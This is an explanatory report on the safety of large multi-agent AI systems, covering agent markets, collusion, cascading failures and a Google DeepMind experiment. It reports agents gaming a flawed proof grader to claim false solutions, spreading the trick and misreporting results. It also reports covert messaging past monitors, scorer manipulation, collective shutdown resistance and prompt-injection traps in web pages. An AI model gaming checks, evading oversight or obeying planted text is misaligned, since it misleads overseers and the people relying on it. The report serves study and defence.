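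Some of the rules work through prices. The authors suggest a fee for adding information to a shared database, with a much higher rate for an entry that is 95% redundant, because clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. They also consider a tiny tax on each interaction, though they acknowledge it would have drawbacks. At one cent a request, a shopping agent that checked a bicycle's price six times an hour would cost its owner about $10 a week. Checking once an hour would cost $1.68, so most owners would probably have their agents check less often.

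Safety checks might put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive than careless ones. The proposed remedy is to offer safety certificates, in the hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. Certification will be difficult for complex tasks whose risk nobody can estimate in advance.

Human overseers and automated monitors would watch the market for signs of wider trouble. They would keep some of their thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. Law would cover risks that the market cannot. One suggestion is that a group of agents could be liable as a unit, as a company is for its employees' work. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents, and regulators could stop any one group from accumulating too much computing power.

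Tomašev and colleagues believe a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see and regulate messages and payments between agents, whereas a model's internal reasoning is opaque. This advantage would shrink if agents coordinated through hidden signals. It also depends on keeping the agents inside the market.

### How far to seal off a market

Most of the thinking about market boundaries comes from an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. The economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and the reverse. People might design such an economy, or it might grow without a plan. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for one that is accidental, vast and highly permeable.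 In the extreme case, agents would take part in the existing human economy.

The table gives invented examples of four degrees of sealing.

| Degree | Example | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Agents trade simulated goods for play money | A crash harms nobody outside | Nobody receives real goods or services |
| Mostly sealed | Agents have their own currency, and owners can exchange only a limited amount for dollars | Losses spread slowly, which gives people time to respond | The limits also delay useful trade |
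| Partly open | Agents pay in dollars, but a person approves large purchases | Most everyday business can go ahead | Reviewers may miss harm spread over many small actions |
| Open | Agents trade wherever people do | Agents are as useful as possible | Fraud or a crash reaches people at machine speed |

To illustrate the risk of open markets, the authors cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. In an accidental and permeable agent economy, a similar collapse could spread to the rest of the economy. But they also write that a completely sealed market "would be useless", because people want agents to obtain things in the real world. They expect the right degree of sealing to vary by sector, with higher-stakes sectors requiring stricter testing in sealed environments.

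Their main idea for a middle course is a separate currency for agents. Suppose a shopper can convert at most $1,000 a day into it. A malfunctioning shopping agent could waste the day's allowance but could not spend the shopper's savings. The limit would also prevent a working agent from buying a $1,200 bicycle that day.

A separate currency could also give everyone equal bargaining power, if each person's agent started with the same amount. For example, Anna's and Boris's agents each have 100 tokens and want the last room in a hotel, which is worth 60 tokens to Anna and 40 to Boris. If Anna's agent pays Boris's 25 tokens to give way, Anna has the room and 75 tokens, while Boris has 125. Neither would want to swap, so the result meets a standard of fairness that the authors take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. They concede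 that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully with the same allowance.

### Contracts without a central intermediary

Somebody has to run the directory, log and judges in such a market. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of these systems and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. ARIA prefers to avoid creating a central operator. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million in funding, several times as much as the multi-agent fund.

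ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind the programme, describes infrastructure that would let agents make contracts with each other securely and without intermediaries. ARIA uses "contract" broadly, to include security protocols as well as legal agreements. Today, two people's agents would probably have to deal through a platform that sets the rules, charges fees and can see everything. ARIA wants agents to find each other, negotiate and check each other's promises directly, while keeping their owners' information private.

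One of ARIA's examples is a delivery van that pays residents for the pollution it causes. No one would draft a contract over two pence, but agents could agree on one almost for free. A van that owed two pence to each of thirty homes on a street would pay 60 pence to drive through, so it would take the street if the detour cost £1 but not if it cost 40 pence. Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, proposed the idea. In another example, a lender's agent proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

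Programmable cryptography and secure hardware would enforce such agreements. The cryptography can process data while it remains encrypted, or prove that a computer did a calculation correctly. The hardware uses special chips for similar purposes. ARIA acknowledges that the cryptography is still impractical for many uses and that the hardware, though usable now, offers weaker guarantees.

The agents would also have to negotiate well. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an exploratory project by Samuele Marro and colleagues on whether language-model agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and follow contracts automatically. ARIA is setting up an Arena, where teams will compete to test secure coordination in digital and physical settings.

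ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem from alignment (making an agent faithful to its user's preferences) and hopes to make progress even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned". This separation is useful for research, but it limits what the contracts can achieve, because a contract can ensure that two agents keep their promises to each other without ensuring that the promises are good for anyone else. For example, two sellers' agents could use such contracts to bind themselves to a high price. ARIA's list of new possibilities for agents also includes hiding the nature of their dealings from oversight, which the multi-agent fund treats as a danger.

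The proposals also conflict over records. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent log of transactions and decisions, while ARIA wants agents to be able to prove that they have forgotten information. A log could perhaps store proof of the deletion without the deleted data, but an investigator tracing a harmful decision might need the information that an agent had deleted under the contract.

### Societies of agents

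In September 2026 Google and Google DeepMind set up the DeepMind Institute, which *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes as a forum for their own and outside researchers. Eight days later the institute published an essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which says that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model.

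They think much of that ability comes from the arrangements between agents. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" of models, memories and tools. They add that well-organised combinations can often outperform single models that are nominally smarter. Neely, a consultant in Sydney, accepts this but disputes the essay's claim that performance does not depend directly on whether a person or an AI fills a role. That may be true of the quality of the work, but Neely insists that a named person must still answer for the whole system.

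*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with the essay, made a bolder case six months earlier. It calls the idea of a single, all-powerful machine mind "almost certainly wrong" and argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding how the whole system managed the economy.

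They also cite an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Nobody had trained them to debate, but their reasoning contained exchanges of questions and corrections between different points of view. The researchers deliberately encouraged such exchanges and found that these helped explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

The history makes a social route to AGI easier to imagine, but a handful of past transitions is too few to estimate how probable it is. The experiment is better evidence that debate improves reasoning. It may even weaken the case for networks, because the debates took place inside a single model, and a model that can debate with itself may not need other agents for that purpose.

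Evans and colleagues propose institutions for agents rather than ARIA's contracts. These would be modelled on courts and markets, with defined roles that different agents or people could fill. A court works because everyone knows what a judge does, whoever the judge is. Like the market operators in *Distributional AGI Safety*, these institutions would need authority over the agents that use them. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another.

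### Fast-improving models and identical copies

Single models have improved quickly since Tomašev and colleagues wrote. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or test that would settle whether AGI had arrived.

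Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more informative. In this test, an AI system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Bratton and colleagues could cite the difference as evidence that ability depends heavily on what surrounds a model, although the improvement did not require a network of specialised agents.

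Tomašev and colleagues partly answer this by saying that specialised models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, and a frontier agent can do all of them for $2 each. If specialists can do 950 of them for 20 cents each and the frontier agent does the other 50, the total cost falls from $2,000 to $290. The saving explains why companies might build networks, but the frontier agent alone could do everything this network can. The cost argument therefore gives more support to the prediction that specialised agents will spread than to the claim that general ability will appear in networks first.

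The authors' stronger reply is that their safeguards would be useful even if the first AGI were a single model. If one company built an AGI, others might follow, and those systems would also interact. Coordination between them could then matter greatly. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself.

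This kind of theory can show that patchwork AGI is possible and what could produce it, but not how likely it is or when it would happen. Those depend on facts outside the argument, such as how quickly the cost of delegation will fall compared with the cost of frontier models. Tomašev and colleagues call the scenario "highly plausible" but give no probability or date. Experiments can at least measure how much better teams of agents perform than single agents on particular tasks.

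Another objection is that agents built on the same model may have little to offer one another. The authors see some benefit in copies, which may be less likely to pursue conflicting goals, and they rely on tools and scaffolding to make agents specialise. That works for a job like the financial report, where the agents need access to different things, but it works less well when agents are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

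Suppose five agents check a claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so the four extra agents add expense without improving accuracy.

The proposed safeguards have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues write that their layers will be robust if the failures are largely uncorrelated. Four independent layers that each missed one attack in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. But if the AI judge, the monitors and the traders all used the same model, a message that deceived one might deceive the others. A market operator could reduce this risk by requiring judges and monitors to use different models from the traders, though the choice would be limited because there are only a few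 leading developers.

### The leakage problem

A market for agents is valuable because it affects the real world, but any connection to the real world can let harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem" and do not claim to have solved it. They propose defining, monitoring and controlling every channel in and out of the market, and having people verify actions before they affect real systems.

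They also admit that human checks may not be enough. If 10,000 agents each took one outside action a minute, and a person needed a minute to review each action, the market would need 10,000 reviewers constantly on duty. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take 100 reviewers, but somebody would have to identify those actions. A capable network might overwhelm the reviewers, manipulate them, or split a dangerous action into parts that looked safe.

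Owners also have reasons to weaken the seal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues observe that no single person or company controls how permeable the agent economy is. Suppose fifty bicycle shops each earn $100 a day in a sealed market. Any shop can earn $30 more by letting its agent trade outside too, but each shop that does so adds a risk that costs each of the fifty an average of $1 a day. One shop acting alone gains $29. If all fifty do it, each earns $130 and loses $50, leaving $80, which is $20 less than in the sealed market.

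An operator could forbid outside trading, but shops might then leave for a market with looser rules. Preventing that would require laws or an agreement between markets, perhaps across borders. It could also require an authority similar to the privileged overseer that Schmidt Sciences rules out in the call for proposals, although the authority would not have to deploy agents itself. The fund that *Distributional AGI Safety* helped inspire may therefore be unable to support the most centralised form of the paper's remedy.

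Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow, controllable markets and comparing several designs. A trial among fifty bicycle shops could show which limits on outside trade prevent losses without driving the shops away. Those limits would be much harder to apply to agents that already trade on the open internet, because their owners never agreed to join a market with rules.

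## Theory: how interacting agents fail together

Market rules protect people only from failures that somebody has thought of. Hammond and colleagues' broad list of how groups of agents go wrong includes three failure modes, which differ in what the agents are trying to do, and seven risk factors that make those failures more likely. It leaves out dangers that a single agent would pose in much the same way.

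### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in simulated driving. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. Either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only two.

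Conflict arises between agents whose goals only partly agree. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that the agents could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

Suppose the town has ten restaurants with twenty tables each, and forty people want to eat out. The first twenty assistants each reserve a table at all ten restaurants, which uses up all 200 tables. Twenty people have dinner, 180 tables stand empty, and the other twenty people eat at home. If the assistants had cancelled their spare tables as soon as their users chose, all forty could have eaten out.

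Each assistant served its own user faithfully, so alignment alone does not prevent conflict. Hammond and colleagues consider this one of the main lessons for AI safety research.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high together. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. These higher margins, which drivers pay for, are indirect evidence of collusion. Pricing algorithms can collude without being told to or communicating with each other, because each can learn from experience that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

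More capable models should help with only some of these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable assistant would reserve the tables faster. In one experiment they cite, three models that are now old tried to pass secret messages while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%.

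### What makes failure more likely

Each risk factor can contribute to several kinds of failure. Hammond and colleagues say that their categories overlap and the list may be incomplete. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) generalises many of their risks and pays more attention to consequences for whole systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues gave the Australian government a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries.

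Information asymmetry means that one agent knows something relevant that another does not. Suppose a seller's agent would accept $300 for a used bicycle and a buyer's agent would pay $400. If neither knows the other's limit, the seller's agent may hold out for $420 and lose a sale that would have benefited both sides. Better reasoning may not prevent this, because each side has a reason to conceal its limit.

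Developers and users create selection pressure by keeping the agents that do well and dropping the rest. If they judge agents by how far those agents outperform rivals, they may favour agents that harm rivals. The choice of model also affects whether agents keep cooperating. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of agents play a repeated game of cooperation in which later generations inherited successful strategies. Agents built on Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while those built on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined.

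Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents cannot make believable promises, but anything that makes promises believable can also help people who make threats. For example, ransomware attackers, who lock victims' files and demand payment, would earn more if victims could be sure of getting their files back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack disabled its leaders. The threat was believable partly because people would have had little chance to stop the system once it was triggered, which also made a false alarm more dangerous.

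The other four factors are network effects, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and multi-agent security. They matter most for the fund's questions because they depend heavily on how many agents there are and how they are connected.

### Network effects

A small error can grow as it passes from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

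On average, each step lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. A developer who tested a single rewrite might well have accepted it. The experiment does not separate false statements from missing ones, and a humorous rewrite will drop some details anyway. It is therefore better evidence that agents in a chain lose information than that they invent falsehoods.

Agents that share an underlying model can also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the agents have the same weakness and meet the same conditions, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average number of failures is the same, but a company with enough staff to deal with 25 failures could not cope with 1,000.

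The connections between agents can also change. Agents may come to deal mostly with other agents, because those answer faster and cost less than people. On one online forum, bots that were supposed to improve the discussion talked among themselves and crowded out the human members. Hammond and colleagues add that one developer's update could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents.

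### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that react to one another can form a feedback loop, in which each action triggers the next. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon repriced a biology textbook in response to each other until one listed it for about $24 million.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two bots sell the same book, and the first always charges 1% less than the second, while the second always charges 25% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. If the second bot charged only 1% more, the multiplier would be 0.9999, and because that is below one, the price would fall very slowly.

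Some unstable systems cycle instead of moving ever further in one direction. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, a program that uses it alone will settle on the best strategy. When several programs use it while interacting, they may cycle through strategies instead, because each keeps adapting to strategies that the others are about to abandon.

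Some auctions reward bidders for bidding what an item is worth to them. Automatic bidders can spoil such an auction if their bids never settle at those values. A designer could therefore prove that truthful bidding is the best strategy and still not get truthful bids.

Chaos is a more extreme possibility, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different result. In mathematical models of learning agents, chaos can become normal as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among the most capable AI systems when they published in February 2025. Most of the research used small, abstract games, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often deployed agents would produce it.

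### Emergent agency

Emergent agency covers the fund's questions about collective abilities and goals. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues suggest that narrow tools for planning research, predicting molecular properties and making chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Patchwork AGI would be a much broader case of emergent agency.

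Goals are harder to identify than abilities. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict its behavior. They imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot filters out unwanted posts or tries to keep people reading, but together the bots steer users' political views in one direction.

A group of agents might also come to resist shutdown, even if no agent in it would resist its own. If agents rely on one another to finish their tasks, each has a reason to keep the others running.

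There is less evidence for emergent agency than for any other risk factor, and it is the only one for which Hammond and colleagues could not provide a separate case study. Simple robots had built structures together without central control, but the researchers knew of no group of advanced AI agents whose collective agency posed an obvious risk.

### Multi-agent security

Two AI models can together do harm that either would rarely do alone, although security experts often assume that an agent with limited abilities can do only limited harm. Jones and colleagues tested this assumption by pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had fewer safeguards. When asked for code with security flaws, the pair produced it 43% of the time, while single models did so less than 3% of the time. Hammond and colleagues do not call this emergent behaviour, because the models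 only combined abilities they already had.

Using one AI model to supervise another raises a related problem. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model from Meta on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would receive high scores. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another AI model, and never when told that the scorer was a person.

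### A simple model of a cascade

A cascade is a failure, false belief or attack that passes from agent to agent. In the earlier example, an attack spread widely when a market grew from 800 agents to 1,200, because each agent gained contacts. The illustration below, which also uses invented numbers, starts with one hijacked agent. It holds each agent's contacts at 20 and varies *p*, the chance that a recipient obeys the malicious message and passes it on.

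Each hijacked agent therefore hijacks *R* = 20*p* others on average, and the expected number of new cases in round *n* is *R*ⁿ.

| Chance of obeying (*p*) | New cases per case (*R*) | New cases in round 10 | New cases in round 20 | New cases in round 30 | Total by round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 6 | 38 | 237 | 1,419 |

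At 4%, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.8), or five cases. At 6%, round 30 alone adds about 237 new cases.

The change is sudden because every round multiplies the number of new cases by the same factor. The expected total is five cases when *p* is 4%, ten at 4.5% and 50 at 4.9%. At 5%, each case causes one new case on average, and the expected total no longer has a limit.

A developer could easily miss the difference. In 100 trials on a single agent, the message would succeed about four times at the lower rate and six times at the higher one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The developer would need nearly 2,000 trials of each version to tell the two rates apart reliably.

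A single trial on the whole population could also mislead a researcher into concluding that the population was safe. Even at 6%, about two outbreaks in three die out by chance, usually within a few rounds. The remaining third grow much larger than the averages in the table, with roughly 700 new cases in round 30.

The model assumes an unlimited population, so with a million agents it would predict more cases than there are agents by round 66. But as the outbreak grew, more and more messages would reach agents that the attack had already hijacked. If all million agents were equally easy to hijack, an outbreak that took hold at 6% would stop at about 314,000 agents, the same share as in the market of 1,200. If 60,000 particular agents always obeyed the message and the rest never did, the outbreak would begin in the same way but stop at about 19,000.

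The model also leaves out immunity and repair. If owners noticed hijacked agents and shut them down after an average of ten messages, *R* would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out. Running many agents on the same AI model could also be an advantage, because one update from the developer might protect every copy at once, though an attacker could then change the message.

Random mixing is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because real networks have busy and quiet members. Suppose 95% of agents have ten contacts each and 5% have 210. The average is still 20, but the busy agents take part in more than half of all dealings, so they are likely to receive the message early. At 4% per contact, a busy agent hijacks 8.4 others, and the average for all new cases rises from 0.8 to about 4.6. The outbreak that died after five cases would now spread rapidly. Closed groups limit the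 spread, because their members keep sending the message to one another.

Gu and colleagues, whose work Hammond and colleagues cite, simulated such an attack with real models. A single doctored image spread through simulated networks of up to a million agents, and the number of rounds needed to reach them all grew only with the logarithm of the population. If cases doubled every round, 1,000 agents would take about ten rounds and a million about twenty. Google DeepMind later measured a different kind of spread in an experiment with 100 mathematical agents, in which agents copied a way of cheating.

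### Hostile web content and agents that react alike

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes web pages and other online material that people design to mislead or take over visiting agents. An attacker may not need to send agents anything, because the trap changes what an agent reads rather than the agent itself, much as someone might alter a road sign to misdirect a self-driving car.

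The March 2026 Google DeepMind paper sorts traps by their target: either an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the dynamics of a group of agents, or the person who supervises the agent. Traps for individual agents have the most evidence. In one study, hidden text in web pages changed models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. In another, simple attacks at least partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the attackers fully achieved their goals much less often.

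The paper adds to the theory of groups by describing what it calls systemic traps. Some of these work only because many agents react to the same information in the same way. In a congestion trap, for example, a false report sends many agents after the same limited resource, though it would cause no trouble if only one agent believed it.

Suppose a booking site can handle 600 requests a minute and 1,000 agents use it. If each agent tossed a coin every minute to decide whether to send a request, the site would receive about 500 a minute and would almost never be overloaded. If all the agents read the same report and reasoned alike, the site would receive either 1,000 requests or none.

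*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a simulation of a similar problem without an attacker. In each round, agents built on language models decided independently whether to ask for a unit of a limited resource. They often did worse than if they had decided by coin toss, and more capable agents made overload more frequent. The agents fell into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic groups.

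A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not stop a congestion trap, because a false report doesn't have to contain any. A true report could cause the same rush. Limiting how many agents act at once would help in both cases, as would using a greater variety of models.

Two other systemic traps exploit how agents respond to shared signals. In one, an attacker might use false news to start a chain reaction, with each agent's response becoming news for the next. In the other, an attacker might plant a public signal that pricing agents learn to treat as a cue to raise prices together. Franklin and colleagues also include harmful material that an attacker splits into harmless-looking parts, and Sybil attacks on a group's decisions. These attacks depend more on how agents combine information or count votes than on whether they think alike.

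The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Matija Franklin, the paper's lead author, as writing on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper is more cautious about systemic traps, describing them as a "more theoretical attack surface" that is expected to appear as agent economies grow.

Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept may cover only part of an attack or use a simpler system. For example, researchers have shown that fake traffic reports can herd drivers who use navigation apps. This finding makes a similar attack on AI agents plausible, but it doesn't show how a large population of agents would respond. Franklin and colleagues say that many types of trap still lack standard tests.

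### The flash crash of 2010

The closest precedent for this kind of failure occurred on 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Trading volume over that period was almost eight times what it had been the day before.

According to research cited by Franklin and colleagues, one large automated sell order set off the crash. High-speed trading programs bought from one another and quickly sold again. Other buyers withdrew, so each sale pushed prices further down and led to more sales. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies did not blame the programs for causing the crash, but that experts widely accept that the programs contributed to it.

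The crash shows that programs can form a damaging feedback loop while each follows its own rules, and can do so faster than people can react. It also supports the idea of circuit breakers, since a temporary trading halt was part of the response. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for other groups of agents, as well as controlling when models receive updates and limiting how many agents may interact.

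These remedies are easier to apply to a stock market than to the open internet. An exchange can stop all trading in a share, and investigators can reconstruct events from price and order records. AI agents may deal with one another through thousands of services, in ordinary language, with no operator who can pause them all. The damage may also be harder to undo. Nobody can reverse a leak of a customer's medical records, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses the same day and exchanges cancelled some of the most distorted trades.

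In other respects AI agents may be safer than the trading programs of 2010. An agent built on a language model often takes seconds or minutes to act, so people have more time to intervene. It can also question an absurd price, which a simple trading rule cannot. This ability would help less if most agents used the same few models and made the same mistake. Trading firms, by contrast, wrote different programs because each wanted to outperform the others.

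Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model mathematically how AI adoption could make financial markets more fragile. In their model, three effects reinforce one another: predictions that change the prices they forecast, algorithms that act alike, and people's growing dependence on AI. The last effect matters for the comparison with 2010 because people who depend on AI may be less able to step in when it goes wrong.

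### Tomašev on failure at scale

Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* and *AI Agent Traps*, discussed large numbers of agents in an interview in June 2026. Montti (2026) reported his remarks on 24 June in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, an article for Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers. The interview was probably the podcast episode *When millions of AI agents meet*, which Google DeepMind released on 23 June. The directory moon.fm (2026) lists episode chapters on security and traps, and on "cognitive monoculture".

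The article's summary gives Tomašev's point as "any system at scale will naturally fail". The headline goes well beyond that by presenting a scientist's remark as an admission by the company, and a general statement about large systems as a judgment on the agents in use today.

If each of a million agents failed once in ten years, about 274 would fail every day. The danger depends on how many more failures each one causes. If each caused 0.8 more on average, the daily total would be about 1,370, which operators could plan for, but if each caused 1.2 more, any of the 274 could start a chain of failures that reached a large share of the agents.

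## Experiment: one hundred agents, a flawed grader and a split over cheating

On 3 September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five Google DeepMind colleagues, including Nenad Tomašev, published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a detailed record of a failure that spread among the company's own agents. According to The Next Web, the researchers had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and had not planned to study cheating.

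### How the contest worked

The researchers ran 100 agents, all on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had the same core instructions, as the technology site tbreak reports, but each had a randomly chosen persona with its own mathematical interests. The researchers told them they were peers at a scientific conference and should collaborate.

The agents had 71 statements to prove, ranging from easy exercises to questions that mathematicians had not settled. One of the open questions was whether a Fermat number, such as 17 or 257, can be divisible by a square number larger than one. All the statements were in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

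Agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the grading program accepted a proof, the system copied the file into the library. It also locked the problem permanently to the agent that had submitted first, so no other agent could earn credit for it.

Every agent's instructions said that proofs must be genuine, and that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give it "zero credit". Only the grader enforced this. It checked that a file ran in Lean, avoided a few forbidden commands and left the wording of the theorem unchanged, but not that the wording still had its original meaning. A teacher would make a similar mistake by checking that a pupil had copied the exam question correctly but missing a note that redefined "prime" as "odd".

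### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. An agent called prover-theta then ran into a minor fault in how the grader read answers. While working around it, prover-theta found a much larger gap, which let it turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs.

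The grader accepted the false proof, and the system filed it in the library. Other agents searching the library for good techniques found the trick, figured out how it worked and copied it into their notes. Some later shared it in messages. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

That is one problem every 48 seconds, about twice the rate when the agents were solving problems honestly. The comparison understates how much the trick could speed up the work, because the agents had probably solved the easier problems first.

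The library made each accepted file available to all 100 agents at once, whereas in the simple model of a cascade an attack has to pass from contact to contact. A small minority of agents was enough to empty the problem list, and the spread stopped because there were no problems left to solve.

### What the 14% counts

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
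|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Disregarded the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The 14% in the headline of The Next Web's article is the share of agents that were either exploiters or converts. The share of false solutions was much higher, at 34 out of 71, or 48%.

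The chance that an agent will cheat when it knows how is higher than 14%, because most of the agents never knew. Of the 38 in every 100 that noticed the trick, 14 used it, or 37%. Of the 29 that held back at first, five later cheated, or 17%.

Even these rates are rough. The agents that noticed the trick were probably the ones that read the library most, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. An agent that noticed but wrote nothing about it would be hard to tell from one that never noticed, so fewer than 62 agents may have been unaware.

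All the agents ran on the same model, so the split must have come from their personas, chance and what each had read by a given moment. A developer who tested one copy might have seen any of the four kinds of behaviour.

The developer would most likely have seen no cheating in a one-hour test of a single agent. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in an hour. Among 100 such agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and the others can then learn of it through a shared library.

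### Why the rules rewarded cheating

Clark (2026), in issue 472 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, gives the reasons the converts recorded for changing course. Some concluded that the organisers' threat was empty. The agent prover-mu had treated losing credit as a risk, but after seeing false proofs enter the library without consequence, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

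Other agents responded to the lock. One was halfway through a real proof when a cheating agent submitted first, and it lost all its work. Prover-nu tried to keep up "with math alone" but switched to cheating after losing repeatedly. As the list of open problems shrank, another agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

An example with invented numbers illustrates how badly the incentives were set. Suppose each accepted proof earns one point, an honest agent has a 20% chance of proving a hard theorem in an hour, and a false proof takes five minutes. Honest work then earns an average of 0.2 points an hour, while cheating earns 12 points an hour if the grader catches nothing. Even if the grader caught nine out of ten false proofs, cheating would earn 1.2 points an hour, six times as much as honest work.

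The threatened penalty would have been too weak to change this even if the agents had believed in it. An agent whose false proof earned zero credit was no worse off than one that submitted nothing. If each detected cheat had also taken away one point the agent had already earned, the same agent would have lost almost ten points an hour.

The lock put honest agents at a further disadvantage. If ten cheating agents each need eight minutes per false proof, they can clear 34 problems in about 27 minutes. An honest agent that needs an hour will earn nothing, however good its proof is.

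Google DeepMind could have left every problem open and given credit for each correct proof, so a false proof would not have deprived other agents of credit. But many agents might then have worked on the same problem. A provisional lock would be a compromise. The first agent to submit a proof would hold the problem for an hour, and the lock would become permanent only if no other agent showed the proof was false.

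### Why the objectors could not stop it

The agent prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened and told three other agents, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It filed reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems.

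Prover-rho confirmed in a private test that the trick worked but did not submit it. It announced the fraud on the public board, reported the flaw and quit. By then, according to its post, all the problems had already been solved.

Words like "appalled" may only reflect how a language model writes when given the role of a mathematician at a corrupt conference. The agents' actions are better evidence. Prover-rho, for example, had a working cheat and did not use it. The groups' behavior overlapped somewhat, however, because some converts reported the flaw and proposed repairs while also exploiting it.

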